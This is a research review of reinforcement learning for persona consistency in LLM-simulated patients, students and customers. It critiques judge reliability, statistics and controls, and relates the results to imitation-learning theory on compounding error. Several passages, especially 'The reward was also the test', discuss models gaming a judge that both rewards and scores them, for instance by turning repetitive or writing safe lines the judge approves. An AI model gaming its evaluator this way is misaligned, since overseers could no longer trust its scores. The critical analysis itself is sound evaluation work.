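The sample conversations in the appendix, which include the judge's verdicts, show some problems with scoring each line in isolation. In one, the persona is Ethan, a sustainability coordinator at a brewery in Wisconsin, where he has lived all his life. He tells his conversation partner that he grew up in the Pacific Northwest and works in search and rescue. The judge marks this line as inconsistent, along with the next one, in which he describes rescuing a hiker from a cliff. His last three lines are about the same invented career, but they all pass because each could plausibly come from an environmentalist. The conversation scores 0.6 even though Ethan never returns to his own biography.

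Anaís, a social work student from Chicago, scores a perfect 1.0. All five of her lines are about food bringing people together, and two begin with the same sentence thanking her partner for his interest. The researchers noticed a similar pattern in the untrained models, where Llama's conversations were more varied than Mistral's and scored lower. They suggest a trade-off between richness and stability. A model rewarded for this score could therefore raise it by becoming more repetitive.

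Some of the judge's verdicts also contradict its explanations. Its prompt tells it to answer YES when a line contradicts the persona. One college student, who likes to connect ideas across subjects, spends five lines linking Zeus to tragedy, justice and Greek philosophy. The judge explains that three of these lines fit the student's style but answers YES for each, so the conversation scores 0.4 instead of the 1.0 that the explanations support. Another student is supposed to learn by proposing case studies but discusses Napoleon without proposing any. That conversation scores 1.0, even though three of its five lines contradict the persona according to the judge's explanations.

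In the mental-health samples, YES instead means that the line is consistent, so the judge must have had a different prompt for that role. If the judge tends to favour YES or NO, this would raise scores in one role and lower them in another. Scores are therefore easier to compare between training methods than between roles.

### Agreement with people

To check the judge, Abdulhai and colleagues asked thirty people to rate 75 lines from 1 (completely inconsistent) to 6 (completely consistent), and counted ratings of 4 or above as consistent. For prompt-to-line consistency, the judge agreed with the human ratings 74.55% of the time in open-ended conversation, 90.00% in education and 88.18% in mental health.

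They also report Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If $P_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $P_e$ is the rate expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

The averages in the main text don't match the tables:

| Comparison | Agreement, text | Agreement, tables | Kappa, text | Kappa, tables |
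|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with people | 76.73% | 80.03% | 0.400 | 0.552 |
| People with each other | 69.16% | 72.91% | 0.063 | 0.303 |

The judge-human kappa of 0.400 can't be the average of the values in the table, because their averages are 0.62 for education, 0.52 for mental health and 0.49 for open-ended conversation. The researchers also quote the first two averages. The text may have kept numbers from an earlier version of the study.

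In both versions the judge agrees with people more than people agree with each other. The raters' level of agreement was easy to exceed, because a kappa of 0.3 means they had only a weak shared idea of what counts as consistent. The comparison may also favour the judge, because the researchers say they aimed to check it against the human consensus, and a consensus of many raters is less noisy than any one of them.

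Thirty of the 75 lines came from trained models. The researchers write that human evaluation supports PPO's improvement, but they don't report the human ratings for each training method. The comparison between PPO, SFT and KTO therefore relies entirely on the judge.

### PPO scored highest in every role

After training, the researchers generated 40 new conversations for each role and method, using 10 personas and the same four lengths as before. The personas were existing ones, so the models had probably met them during training. These are the prompt-to-line scores, with the standard deviation across conversations:

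| Role | Untrained | SFT | KTO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended conversation | 0.619 ± 0.249 | 0.980 ± 0.042 | 0.968 ± 0.062 | 0.981 ± 0.041 |
| Education | 0.824 ± 0.132 | 0.826 ± 0.296 | 0.585 ± 0.285 | 0.994 ± 0.025 |
| Mental health | 0.657 ± 0.207 | 0.561 ± 0.305 | 0.339 ± 0.242 | 0.904 ± 0.154 |

The researchers report that PPO improved consistency over the untrained model by 58.5% in open-ended conversation, 20.6% in education and 37.6% in mental health. These are relative gains. The score rose by 0.362 in open-ended conversation (from 0.619 to 0.981), 0.170 in education and 0.247 in mental health.

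In the abstract, Abdulhai and colleagues write that their method reduces inconsistency by over 55%. Inconsistency is one minus the consistency score, and by that measure the reductions were 95%, 97% and 72%. The abstract's figure is either very cautious or refers to the 58.5% gain in consistency.

The largest gain, in the open-ended score, is the weakest evidence about reinforcement learning, because SFT alone brought the score to 0.980 and PPO added 0.001. On their project page, Abdulhai and colleagues claim an advantage for PPO over SFT only in more complex settings such as therapy and education.

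In mental health, PPO has a large advantage, scoring 0.343 higher than SFT. The standard error is about 0.05 if all 40 conversations are independent. It rises to about 0.11 if there are effectively only 10 independent observations, one per persona, but even then the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. In education the gap is 0.168, with a standard error between 0.05 and 0.09.

Two details make the comparison with the untrained model less reliable. The untrained model's scores are identical to those in the researchers' earlier survey of untrained models, so they probably come from the original conversations rather than 40 new ones. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B according to the main text, but Llama 3 8B, an older release, according to the appendix. If the appendix is right, the "untrained" model isn't the one that training started from. Neither problem affects the comparison between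 PPO, SFT and KTO.

### Only the patients test drift

In two of the three roles there was little drift to prevent. The untrained model's score in education was 0.848 for 10-line conversations and 0.829 for 60-line ones, and in open-ended conversation it rose from 0.488 to 0.714. One reason may be that, as in Ethan's conversation, people tend to state specific facts about themselves early on, and later lines are vaguer and easier to pass. SFT showed little or no decline in these roles either, with its score going from 0.760 to 0.817 in education and from 0.980 to 0.977 in open-ended conversation.

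The untrained model's score fell with length only in mental health:

| Lines | Untrained | SFT | KTO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.738 ± 0.222 | 0.673 ± 0.196 | 0.580 ± 0.260 | 0.953 ± 0.129 |
| 20 | 0.680 ± 0.194 | 0.573 ± 0.314 | 0.380 ± 0.133 | 0.900 ± 0.181 |
| 40 | 0.638 ± 0.186 | 0.473 ± 0.261 | 0.225 ± 0.176 | 0.884 ± 0.127 |
| 60 | 0.571 ± 0.185 | 0.523 ± 0.389 | 0.170 ± 0.129 | 0.877 ± 0.158 |

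In this role, PPO's consistency fell slightly at every step, although Abdulhai and colleagues write that it "remains stable or improves" with length.

Dividing 40 conversations among four lengths leaves 10 for each score in the table. If they are independent, the standard error of the fall from 10 to 60 lines is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_{10}^2 + s_{60}^2}{10}}$$

where $s_{10}$ and $s_{60}$ are the standard deviations at the two lengths. For PPO this is $\sqrt{(0.129^2 + 0.158^2)/10}$, or about 0.06. The falls are:

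- PPO: 0.08 ± 0.06
- SFT: 0.15 ± 0.14
- KTO: 0.41 ± 0.09

Only KTO's fall is clearly different from zero. KTO drifted more than PPO, by 0.33 ± 0.11. SFT fell by 0.07 more than PPO, but the standard error of that difference is 0.15, so we can't tell which of the two drifted more. Detecting a difference of 0.07 at two standard errors would take roughly 170 conversations at each length instead of 10.

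These errors could be somewhat too large. If the same 10 personas appear at every length, comparing each persona with itself across lengths would remove some of the noise, but that requires scores for individual conversations.

SFT's results were also uneven. At 60 lines the standard deviation was 0.389. For scores from 0 to 1 with that average, the largest expected standard deviation is about 0.5, which occurs when every conversation scores either 0 or 1. So some SFT patients stayed in character for most of the conversation while others almost never did, rather than all of them declining gradually.

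Whether PPO or SFT drifted less also depends on how drift is measured. The share of out-of-character lines rose by 7.6 percentage points with PPO, from 4.7% to 12.3%, and by 15 points with SFT, from 32.7% to 47.7%. In relative terms, PPO's share rose more, by a factor of 2.6 compared with 1.5 for SFT. PPO is still clearly better for someone who needs a usable patient, but most of its advantage was already present at 10 lines and so has nothing to do with conversation length.

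### Averages can hide late drift

Each score covers a whole conversation, so a patient who stays in character for 40 lines and then abandons the persona for the last 20 would still score 0.67.

The published averages allow a rough estimate of what happened later on. Suppose the first 40 lines of a 60-line conversation are like a separate 40-line conversation. PPO's average for lines 41 to 60 would then be

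$$\frac{60 \times 0.877 - 40 \times 0.884}{20} \approx 0.86$$

The same calculation for the other stretches gives:

| Lines | Untrained | SFT | KTO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| 11–20 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| 21–40 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.87 |
| 41–60 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.86 |

On these estimates, PPO's consistency drops a little after the first 10 lines and then levels off rather than declining steadily. KTO's patients are almost entirely out of character after line 20, more so than their overall average of 0.170 at 60 lines suggests. The SFT patients' apparent recovery at the end is probably noise, since the standard error of SFT's last estimate is about 0.40, compared with about 0.17 for PPO's.

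The judge already scores every line, so the researchers could settle this by plotting the average verdict for each line number. Their evidence on the trained models covers only the first 60 lines, but they could have run those models for 200 or 300, as they did with untrained ones.

### Was it reinforcement learning that made the difference?

PPO's patients were much more consistent than SFT's, but PPO had several advantages apart from its algorithm, including more training. It started from the SFT model, which had taken about 30 minutes to train, and trained for about 10 more hours. The extra training can't fully explain the result, because KTO also started from the SFT model, trained for another five hours and got worse. PPO raised the SFT model's score from 0.561 to 0.904, so it can improve a patient that is inconsistent after SFT. How well PPO would do without SFT first remains untested.

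A more serious problem is that SFT did not use the judge's scores. The model was trained to copy conversations by all three small models, which had consistency scores of 0.657, 0.665 and 0.863 when playing patients. If each contributed about the same number of lines, the training data had an average consistency of about 0.73, and SFT trained the model to reproduce many lines that the judge rated as out of character. PPO gave such lines a reward near 0.

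The researchers do not report the obvious control, which is to run SFT after removing every line that the judge rejected. That would have left roughly 14,000 of the dataset's 19,500 or so patient lines. They had already scored these lines, so the control would have needed little more than another half-hour of training. A result near 0.90 would have pointed to the judge's verdicts as the cause, while one near 0.56 would have strengthened the case for practice on the model's own replies.

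KTO used the judge's verdicts on a fixed dataset, but its results are too poor to fill this gap. KTO is supposed to make undesirable lines less likely, yet the model produced more of them after training than before. Its score fell from 0.561 to 0.339 in mental health and from 0.826 to 0.585 in education. The training run seems to have gone wrong, so these results are probably not a fair measure of what offline training can do.

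The weights on good and bad examples are one possible cause. If they were equal, with 73% of the lines labelled desirable, the weighted ratio of desirable to undesirable examples would be about 2.7, above the range of 1 to 1.5 that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend. It is hard to tell whether this happened, because the training section of the appendix lists hardware and running times but no weights, learning rates or value for $\beta$. Mixed-up labels could also produce this pattern, since YES has opposite meanings in the education and mental-health samples, but nothing in the paper indicates that the labels were mixed up.

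### The reward was also the test

The same judge supplied PPO's reward and scored the results, so a patient could score well either by being more convincing or by writing lines this judge tends to approve of.

The education scores give some reason to suspect the second. The judge disagreed with people on 10% of education lines, and in the sample conversations it marked down lines that it had approved in its own explanations. Even a perfect student should lose some points to such mistakes, but the PPO student scored 0.994 overall and exactly 1.000 in all the 20-line conversations. The judge may make fewer mistakes on very clear lines, but the PPO model may also have learned to avoid whatever triggers the mistakes.

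The other two measures would have been a useful check, because PPO didn't train on them. The researchers describe computing all three for the trained models but report only prompt-to-line scores.

They did have a different judge, GPT-4o-mini, rate 10 conversations per role on 18 qualities, each on a five-point scale that they converted to percentages. Some of the PPO model's ratings were:

| Quality | Open-ended | Education | Mental health |
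|---|---|---|---|
| Persona quality | 92% | 80% | 65% |
| Goal consistency | 96% | 85% | 80% |
| Coherence | 96% | 90% | 50% |
| Engagement | 84% | 80% | 50% |
| Strategy variety | 68% | 70% | 50% |
| Adaptivity | 72% | 75% | 40% |
| Informativeness | 72% | 55% | 35% |

The mental-health patient, which the training judge found consistent in about 90% of its lines, got 65% for persona quality and only 50% for coherence. The judge's consistency score and the persona rating measure different things, so the gap between 90% and 65% doesn't mean much on its own. The low ratings for adaptivity and informativeness are more worrying, because they are what one would expect from a patient that has learned to repeat safe, in-character lines. But Abdulhai and colleagues didn't report these ratings for the untrained or SFT models, which may have scored just as low. The researchers see the weak mental-health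 ratings as an opportunity for further training.

They also acknowledge that their 30 annotators may not represent the full range of human judgement, especially on ambiguous lines, and that training on all three measures together might produce more robust behaviour. Joint training would make it harder for a model to succeed by being consistently wrong or by sticking to lines that pass in isolation. However, the two measures otherwise left out of training could then no longer serve as independent tests.

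### General ability after PPO

In AlpacaEval-2, the instruction-following test, a language model compares a system's answers with those of a reference system. With an adjustment for answer length, the PPO model won 22.49% of comparisons and the untrained model 22.92%.

This is good evidence that PPO caused little forgetting of that kind. It doesn't show that PPO causes less forgetting than SFT or KTO, because the SFT and KTO models weren't given that test.

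### Whole dialogues or single replies

Abdulhai and colleagues are also unclear about what PPO was trained on. In the main text, they describe generating full dialogues with the current model, scoring every turn, and updating the model. They say they extended OpenRLHF, an open-source training library, to support this. But in the appendix, they describe all three methods as training the model to predict the next line from a stored conversation history.

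The two accounts are consistent if SFT and KTO used the stored histories while PPO used them only as starting points for new dialogues. But the PPO model may instead have written one reply to each stored history and been rewarded for that reply alone. It would then have trained on its own replies but, like the SFT model, never had to continue a conversation in which it had already made a mistake.

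The appendix doesn't give the discount factor, which sets how much credit a line gets for the turns after it. If PPO trained on single replies, or with a discount factor near 0, the "multi-turn" part of the method contributed less than the paper's title implies, and the high scores would mostly reflect a direct reward for each in-character line.

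## Do other studies of personas and simulated users find the same?

Before Abdulhai and colleagues, Ryan Shea and Zhou Yu (2023) used reinforcement learning to make personas more consistent in *Building Persona Consistent Dialogue Agents with Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They argued that supervised training never punishes a chatbot for contradicting its persona. To avoid the expense of having the chatbot generate new conversations for training, they used existing dialogue in which people had marked whether lines agreed with a persona or contradicted it, and they rewarded or punished the lines accordingly. The chatbot became more consistent in automatic tests and human ratings. This training also used a fixed dataset, so that alone can't explain why KTO did so badly for Abdulhai and colleagues.

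Most of the newer evidence comes from studies of simulated users. Four studies from 2026 score a simulated user after SFT and again after RL was added. *MUSE* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulated Chinese speakers asking about subjects such as medicine and law. *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) simulated people contacting businesses through a mobile app. *CustomerSim* (Pruksachatkun, Wan and colleagues, 2026) simulated online shoppers, and *UserLM-R1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated people who receive calls from a business. All four used GRPO or a variant of it, so they test RL methods other than PPO.

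| Study | Base model | What the score measures | Untrained | SFT | SFT + RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, MUSE | Qwen3-8B | Persona consistency over a conversation (0–1) | 0.742 | 0.681 | 0.838 |
| Chen and colleagues, TRACER | Qwen2.5-7B | Same outcome as the real customer | 53.7% | 57.6% | 79.0% |
| Pruksachatkun and colleagues, CustomerSim | Gemma 3 4B | Purchase decisions that fit the persona (0–1) | 0.342 | 0.625 | 0.652 |
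| Zhang and colleagues, UserLM-R1 | Qwen3-8B | Overall quality of a conversation (0–100) | 60.2 | 63.0 | 65.8 |

The model with RL scored highest in all four studies, though by very different margins. Each score is an average over whole conversations, and none of the studies reports these scores by turn. The studies can therefore support the claim that RL produces better simulated people, but they are weak evidence that it reduces drift.

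### Better lines but less consistent conversations

MUSE comes closest to repeating the comparison by Abdulhai and colleagues. Liu and colleagues collected 9,776 real conversations and had a language model write a profile of the user in each one. A simulated user then held a conversation based on the profile, and another model compared this conversation with the real one and revised the profile.

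In one example, a lawyer asks for help with promotional videos and mentions only at the end that he once helped a friend recover 20,000 yuan in unpaid wages. The first profile listed this case as background, so a simulated lawyer would probably have brought it up immediately. Under the revised profile, the model had to discuss other topics before mentioning the case. A persona like this one includes instructions for different stages of the conversation, so the model has to change its behaviour to stay consistent with it.

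For SFT, Liu and colleagues trained the model to reproduce the real users' lines. In the RL stage, the model held whole conversations with an assistant, and a separate reward model scored each of the model's lines 0, 0.5 or 1 for sounding human, fitting the persona and following from the conversation. The reward for a conversation was the average over those lines. The reward model had learned from expert ratings, and its persona consistency scores exactly matched the experts' 79.5% of the time, up from 42.5% before its training.

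Liu and colleagues found that SFT lowered persona consistency from 0.742 to 0.681, and that RL then raised it to 0.838. Abdulhai and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulated patients, whose consistency fell after SFT and rose by a large amount after PPO. But when Liu and colleagues tested single replies, SFT raised fidelity to the persona from 0.910 to 0.959, and RL raised it further to 0.978.

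So imitation made the model better at writing individual lines and, apparently, worse at staying consistent through a conversation. Trouble building on its own earlier lines would explain this, but there are other possible explanations. The test of whole conversations measures whether the role and emotional tendencies stay stable, which differs from whether one reply fits a profile. The SFT model was also copying real people, who aren't perfectly stable either. The fall of 0.061 may also be partly noise, since Liu and colleagues give no error ranges. They describe the SFT model's performance over whole conversations as similar to the untrained model's, which is fair for the average of their four measures (0.683 compared with 0.700).

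UserLM-R1 suggests that SFT doesn't have to weaken a persona. Zhang and colleagues trained their model on generated conversations in which the simulated user reasons about its goals before each reply. Role authenticity, the part of their score closest to persona consistency, rose from 86.3 in the untrained model, which already had the same reasoning instructions, to 90.3 with SFT and 92.3 with RL. RL's largest gain was in progress towards the user's goals, which rose from 39.4 to 46.0.

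### Pressure from the other speaker

A model can also abandon its persona because the other speaker is persuasive. CustomerSim tests this without an LLM judge. Each of its 360 shoppers has preferences, dealbreakers and a list of acceptable products, and talks to a salesperson played by GPT-5.2. The right decision is to buy an acceptable product that the salesperson recommended, or to leave if there was none.

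Even strong models often made the wrong decision. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 73.1% of conversations and Claude Opus 4.8 in 72.3%. In one conversation, the GPT-5.6 shopper asked for sweatpants and listed moisture-wicking fabric as a must-have. The salesperson warned that none of the options were labelled moisture-wicking, and the shopper bought a pair anyway.

Pruksachatkun and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B on women's clothing and tested it on the other four product categories. They report that their method, which adds RL to SFT, raised the average score from the untrained model's 0.417 to 0.652. But the two averages cover different categories. The untrained model scored below 0.40 in all four test categories, so its average must include women's clothing, where it scored 0.812 and the trained models have no score.

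Giving the four test categories equal weight produces the figures in the table: 0.342 for the untrained model, 0.625 after SFT and 0.652 after RL. By this calculation, SFT accounts for about 91% of the improvement. The remaining gain of 0.027 is small compared with its likely error. With 287 personas in the four categories and a success rate $p$ of about 0.64, the standard error of the difference is roughly

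$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.64 \times 0.36}{287}} \approx 0.04$$

This treats the two sets of conversations as independent. RL did better in three categories and SFT did better in one, games. The RL model had also trained for 200 steps in total, compared with 100 for the SFT model. These results give little evidence that RL added anything SFT couldn't have achieved.

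It isn't clear why SFT helped so much. The model was trained on shoppers' lines rewritten to sound more like real people, which should mainly have affected its style. The trained shopper still revealed far too much in its first message, giving 5.7 requirements compared with 3.0 for human shoppers.

Zhang and colleagues tested resistance to manipulation more directly, with 220 conversations covering 11 kinds of trick, such as false urgency and hidden costs. In one example, the model plays a nurse who has worked for 25 years at the Second People's Hospital in Xi'an. A caller verifying her details says she has worked for 26 years at the First Hospital, and a model that agrees has lost part of its persona. The persona fidelity score rose from 66.8 after SFT to 69.7 after RL. These results, which Zhang and colleagues call "turn-level", come from one reply to each trick and don't follow the persona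 over successive turns.

They also had three people compare their larger 32B model with and without RL:

| Test | RL version better | Tie | SFT-only version better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversations | 55 | 32 | 33 |
| Replies to tricks | 67 | 111 | 42 |

Leaving out ties, each split is so uneven that it would occur only about 2% of the time if the two versions were equally good. This is some of the better evidence that RL adds something after SFT, because people made the comparison. But they judged overall quality, so we can't tell whether the improvement was in the persona.

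### Deciding as a real customer would

The largest gain from RL was in TRACER, where Chen and colleagues wanted simulated customers to make the same decisions as the real customers they were based on. This is different from measuring persona consistency. The main outcome was whether the customer gave the business their contact details, which 51.2% of the real customers in the test did.

Chen and colleagues first had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate the real customer's interest after each message from 0 (no reply) to 5 (giving contact details). SFT then taught the model to produce a short rationale, an interest rating and a reply at every turn. In the RL stage, the model held whole conversations with a fixed assistant. Half of the reward depended on ending at the same level of interest as the real customer, another 30% on following a similar path, and the remaining 20% on correct formatting.

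The path reward has to allow for conversations that move at different speeds. Chen and colleagues used *dynamic time warping*, a method that lines up two sequences in order while letting one value match several neighbouring values. With their settings, the reward is

$$R_{\text{path}} = \eta\,\exp\left(-\frac{D + |\hat{T} - T|}{T}\right)$$

where $D$ is the total difference between the aligned ratings, $T$ and $\hat{T}$ are the lengths of the real and simulated conversations, and $\eta$ is 1 normally but 0.2 if the simulated customer's interest barely changes. Suppose the real ratings were 1, 1, 2, 4 and the simulated ones were 1, 2, 4. The simulated 1 can match both real 1s, so $D$ is zero. The conversation is one turn too short, which gives a reward of $e^{-1/4}$, or about 0.78.

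This reward encourages the simulated customer to change when the real person did. A customer that stayed equally sceptical throughout would earn little reward if the real person had gradually become less sceptical.

Only 12.2% of simulated customers gave their contact details after SFT alone, compared with 50.3% after RL, which was almost the same as the rate for real customers. The share of simulated customers who made the same decision as their real counterpart rose from 57.6% to 79.0%. A smaller 4B model improved by a similar amount, from 59.0% to 79.7%.

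People also found the RL version harder to tell apart from real customers. Given a real and a simulated conversation, they identified the real one 61.8% of the time when the simulation came from the SFT model and 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing, when it came from the RL model.

Two comparisons in the study show that RL alone doesn't explain the result. Chen and colleagues trained another simulator, HumanLM, on their data with both SFT and RL. Its RL stage rewards individual responses for matching those of real people. HumanLM made the same decision as the real customer only 57.4% of the time, no better than TRACER after SFT alone. The models differ in size and design, but the choice of reward probably matters a great deal.

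Chen and colleagues also report 74.3% for a version without "multi-turn RL". They distinguish it from the version without any RL, so it presumably received RL on single replies. If so, 16.7 of the 21.4 points gained by RL didn't depend on training on whole conversations. Chen and colleagues also class UserLM-R1 as a method that optimises individual responses, and it too improved after RL. These results make it more plausible that Abdulhai and colleagues could have got much of their improvement without multi-turn training.

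Holding a persona and deciding like a real person also seem to be separate skills. Chen and colleagues tested three commercial models designed for role-play, which matched the real customer's decision on whether to give contact details only 51% to 54% of the time. Always predicting that the customer would give them would have scored 51.2%.

### Rewards aimed at drift

Abdulhai and colleagues' result directly motivated *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which simulated people receiving sales calls about loans and other financial products. The researchers first trained their model, ProfileSim, on real calls with SFT, then used GRPO to train it on whole conversations it generated. After each conversation, another model read all the simulated person's replies and inferred a profile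 from them. The closer this profile was to the assigned one, the higher the reward.

ProfileSim also gets a reward for each reply. One part of it is zero if the reply is too similar to the previous one, which discourages repetition, although the model could still earn this part by alternating between two stock replies. The profile reward is less suited to preventing drift because it is based on a single profile of the whole conversation, so replies that are clearly in character early on could make up for vague or inconsistent ones later. The real calls used for training were also short, averaging seven turns.

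Li and colleagues report that ProfileSim followed its profiles better than all the untrained language models they compared it with, and that each part of the method contributed to the results. The comparison with untrained models can't separate the effect of RL from the effect of SFT on real calls.

*Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) does use PPO and examine change over turns, but it uses "persona drift" in yet another sense. The persona is an assistant's record of what the user prefers, and drift happens when the assistant overwrites a correct record because of a misleading remark. For example, a vegetarian user might ask for a steakhouse because a friend is visiting, and the assistant might conclude that the user now eats meat.

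Their system, CORE, decides whether to commit new evidence to the record, defer the decision or ignore the evidence. It stores a probability for each possible preference and updates it as follows:

$$b_t(v) \propto b_{t-1}(v)\,\exp\big(g_t\,\Delta_t(v)\big)$$

Here $b_t(v)$ is the probability of preference $v$ after turn $t$, $\Delta_t(v)$ is how strongly the latest message supports it, and $g_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of the update. If the system defers or ignores the evidence, $g_t$ is 0 and the record stays the same.

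Suppose the record favours "vegetarian" over "eats meat" by nine to one, and each steakhouse request supports "eats meat" by one unit more than "vegetarian". With $g_t = 1$, each request divides the odds by $e$, or about 2.7. After three requests the odds are $9/e^3$, or about 0.45, so the record now favours "eats meat". A system that never updated would avoid this mistake, but it would also miss a real change of diet.

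CORE, which is based on Llama 3.2 3B, learns to make these decisions through SFT and then PPO. The reward is 35% for choosing the right action, 30% for keeping an accurate record, 25% for the quality of the response and 10% for asking for clarification when appropriate. Part of the evaluation measures how the fit between responses and preferences changes from turn to turn, which makes it better suited to studying drift than a single average.

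In the team's tests, CORE did better than the alternatives, including ordinary SFT and DPO models. But those models don't have CORE's mechanism for updating a record, so we can't tell from the comparison how much PPO contributed. A model that succeeds at remembering a user's diet also may not be able to keep playing a depressed patient, though both tasks involve deciding which parts of a conversation should change the model's behaviour.

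### Offline preference methods

Other researchers have tried to improve persona consistency without having the model hold conversations during training. *PersoDPO* automatically scores replies for coherence and fit to the persona, uses the scores to pair better replies with worse ones, and trains on the pairs with DPO. Persona-aware contrastive learning compares the replies a model writes when given its role description with those it writes without it.

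Both methods aim to improve the next reply to a given conversation, and their evaluations focus on the same thing. Their results are useful evidence that offline preference training can strengthen a persona, which KTO failed to do in the experiments by Abdulhai and colleagues. They don't show whether the persona would last through a long conversation in which the model's earlier replies were its own. It might not, because the SFT model in MUSE improved on single replies but became less consistent over whole conversations.

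### Were the comparisons fair?

The four studies with scores before and after RL all applied it to a model already trained with SFT, so the RL version had more training. In two of the studies, that version was also trained on different conversations. Liu and colleagues kept the most difficult 10% for RL, and Chen and colleagues used 6,312 conversations for SFT and another 1,728 for RL. A fairer comparison would continue SFT on the RL conversations for a similar amount of computing time.

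Another useful control would be to generate conversations with the SFT model, keep only those with a high reward, and train the model on them with SFT. This would use the same source of feedback as RL. In on-policy self-distillation, a model learns from its own outputs with guidance from a copy of itself that is given more information. This could help separate the effect of the reward from the effect of training on the model's own outputs.

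CORE matched training budgets across the methods that shared a base model, but the systems also differed in structure, so this wasn't a controlled comparison between PPO and SFT.

The tests also overlap with the rewards to different degrees. In TRACER, half of the reward is for reaching the real customer's final level of interest. The highest level is defined as giving contact details, which is also the main test outcome. CustomerSim includes its test measure directly in the reward. This is less of a problem than using the same LLM judge for training and testing, because the list of acceptable products is fixed and a shopper can't satisfy it through writing style. The test products also came from categories the model hadn't trained on.

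MUSE and UserLM-R1 reward many of the same qualities in training that they test. Liu and colleagues trained with their own reward model and used DeepSeek-V3 to judge single replies, which reduces the risk that their model only learned to produce what one judge scores highly. Both judges could still give high scores to the same kind of safe, explicit reply.

The human comparisons for TRACER and UserLM-R1 are the most independent of the rewards, and both favoured the RL version. TRACER's conversations had at most 15 user turns, or about 30 messages, which is half the length of the longest conversations Abdulhai and colleagues used to test their trained models.

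## Why might a model trained by imitation drift as a conversation lengthens?

The SFT model in MUSE may have become less consistent over whole conversations because it had trouble building on its own earlier turns. Older research on imitation learning, mostly with robots and games, explains how that could happen.

If Casey, the socially anxious student, stays in character throughout the training conversations, the training data has no examples of what Casey says after announcing a plan to go to a big party. If the model mistakenly has Casey announce such a plan, it must continue from a history unlike any in its training data. Its next line is more likely to be out of character too, which takes the conversation even further from the training data. Researchers call this *compounding error*. The mismatch between the training conversations and the model's own is a form of distribution shift,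 usually called *exposure bias* in text generation because training never exposes the model to its own output.

### How quickly slips add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the cost of imitation can grow with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write the result as

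$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

The expert $\pi^*$ is whoever produced the training examples, and $\pi$ is the imitator. $J$ is the expected total cost over $T$ turns. If each out-of-character line has a cost of 1, $J$ is the expected number of such lines. The slip rate $\epsilon$ is the chance that the imitator departs from the expert at a given turn, measured on histories the expert produced. The imitator has $T$ chances to slip, and each slip can spoil up to $T$ lines, which gives the factor of $T^2$.

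With a 1% slip rate and 60 turns, the bound allows 36 extra out-of-character lines. This is a worst case, and an informal argument in Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, gives a closer estimate. The first slip comes at turn $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$. If the model never recovers, it loses that line and all the later ones, so the expected number of lost lines is

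$$\sum_{t=1}^{60} 0.01 \times 0.99^{\,t-1} \times (61-t) \approx 15.2$$

Average consistency over the 60-turn conversation is then about 0.75. In a 10-turn conversation, the same model would produce only about half a bad line on average, so a conversation six times as long has about 28 times as many bad lines.

But if each slip affects only one line, the expected loss over 60 turns is 0.6 lines. Consistency is 0.99 at every turn, and there is no drift at all. Between these extremes, the result depends on the chance that the model returns to character on the line after a bad one:

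| Chance of recovery at each turn | Out-of-character lines in 60 | Average consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.2 | 0.75 |
| 1% | 12.8 | 0.79 |
| 10% | 4.7 | 0.92 |
| 20% | 2.7 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 0.98 |
| 99% | 0.6 | 0.99 |

If the chance of recovery is $r$, the share of out-of-character lines rises and then levels off at $\epsilon/(\epsilon+r)$. With $r$ at 10%, it never exceeds about 9%, however long the conversation. Compounding error is therefore a serious problem only for a model that rarely recovers.

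### Do simulated patients recover?

The results from Abdulhai and colleagues allow a rough check. If patients never recover, their average score in 10-line conversations, where the patient speaks five times, implies a slip rate, and that rate predicts the score in 60-line conversations:

| Model | Implied slip rate | Predicted score at 60 lines | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10% | 0.29 | 0.571 |
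| SFT | 13% | 0.22 | 0.523 |
| KTO | 18% | 0.16 | 0.170 |
| PPO | 1.6% | 0.79 | 0.877 |

KTO's patients fit the assumption closely, since it predicts scores of 0.40 at 20 lines and 0.23 at 40, and the measured scores were 0.380 and 0.225. Once these patients fell out of character, they seem to have stayed out of character.

The SFT patients drifted much less than the assumption predicts, even allowing for a standard error of about 0.12 on the measured score. This counts against the idea that imitation causes drift through compounding error, since that idea is about SFT. KTO also trained on a fixed dataset, but its run seems to have gone wrong for other reasons.

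The SFT patients may have recovered from many of their slips, or some personas may have been easy and others hard. If half the patients almost never slip and the other half break character immediately and never return to it, the average stays near 0.5 without any recoveries. The large spread in the SFT scores at 60 lines is consistent with something like this. Counting how often the judge marked an in-character line after an out-of-character one would settle the question.

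Even that count could be misleading. Ethan, the brewery employee, would count as recovered because his last three lines passed, although he was still talking about his invented career.

The bounds also limit only how much worse the imitator does than the expert. An imitator that perfectly copies a drifting expert will drift just as much. The SFT model's training data included conversations by the untrained Llama model, whose patients also drifted, so some of the SFT model's drift could be accurate imitation.

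### Learning to recover

Ross and colleagues trained a controller to steer a kart in a racing game by imitating a human player. The track floated in space, so a bad turn could send the kart over the edge. Recording more laps by the human didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were similar and rarely showed how to recover from a bad position. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The imitator sometimes got stuck against one because it had no example of what to do there.

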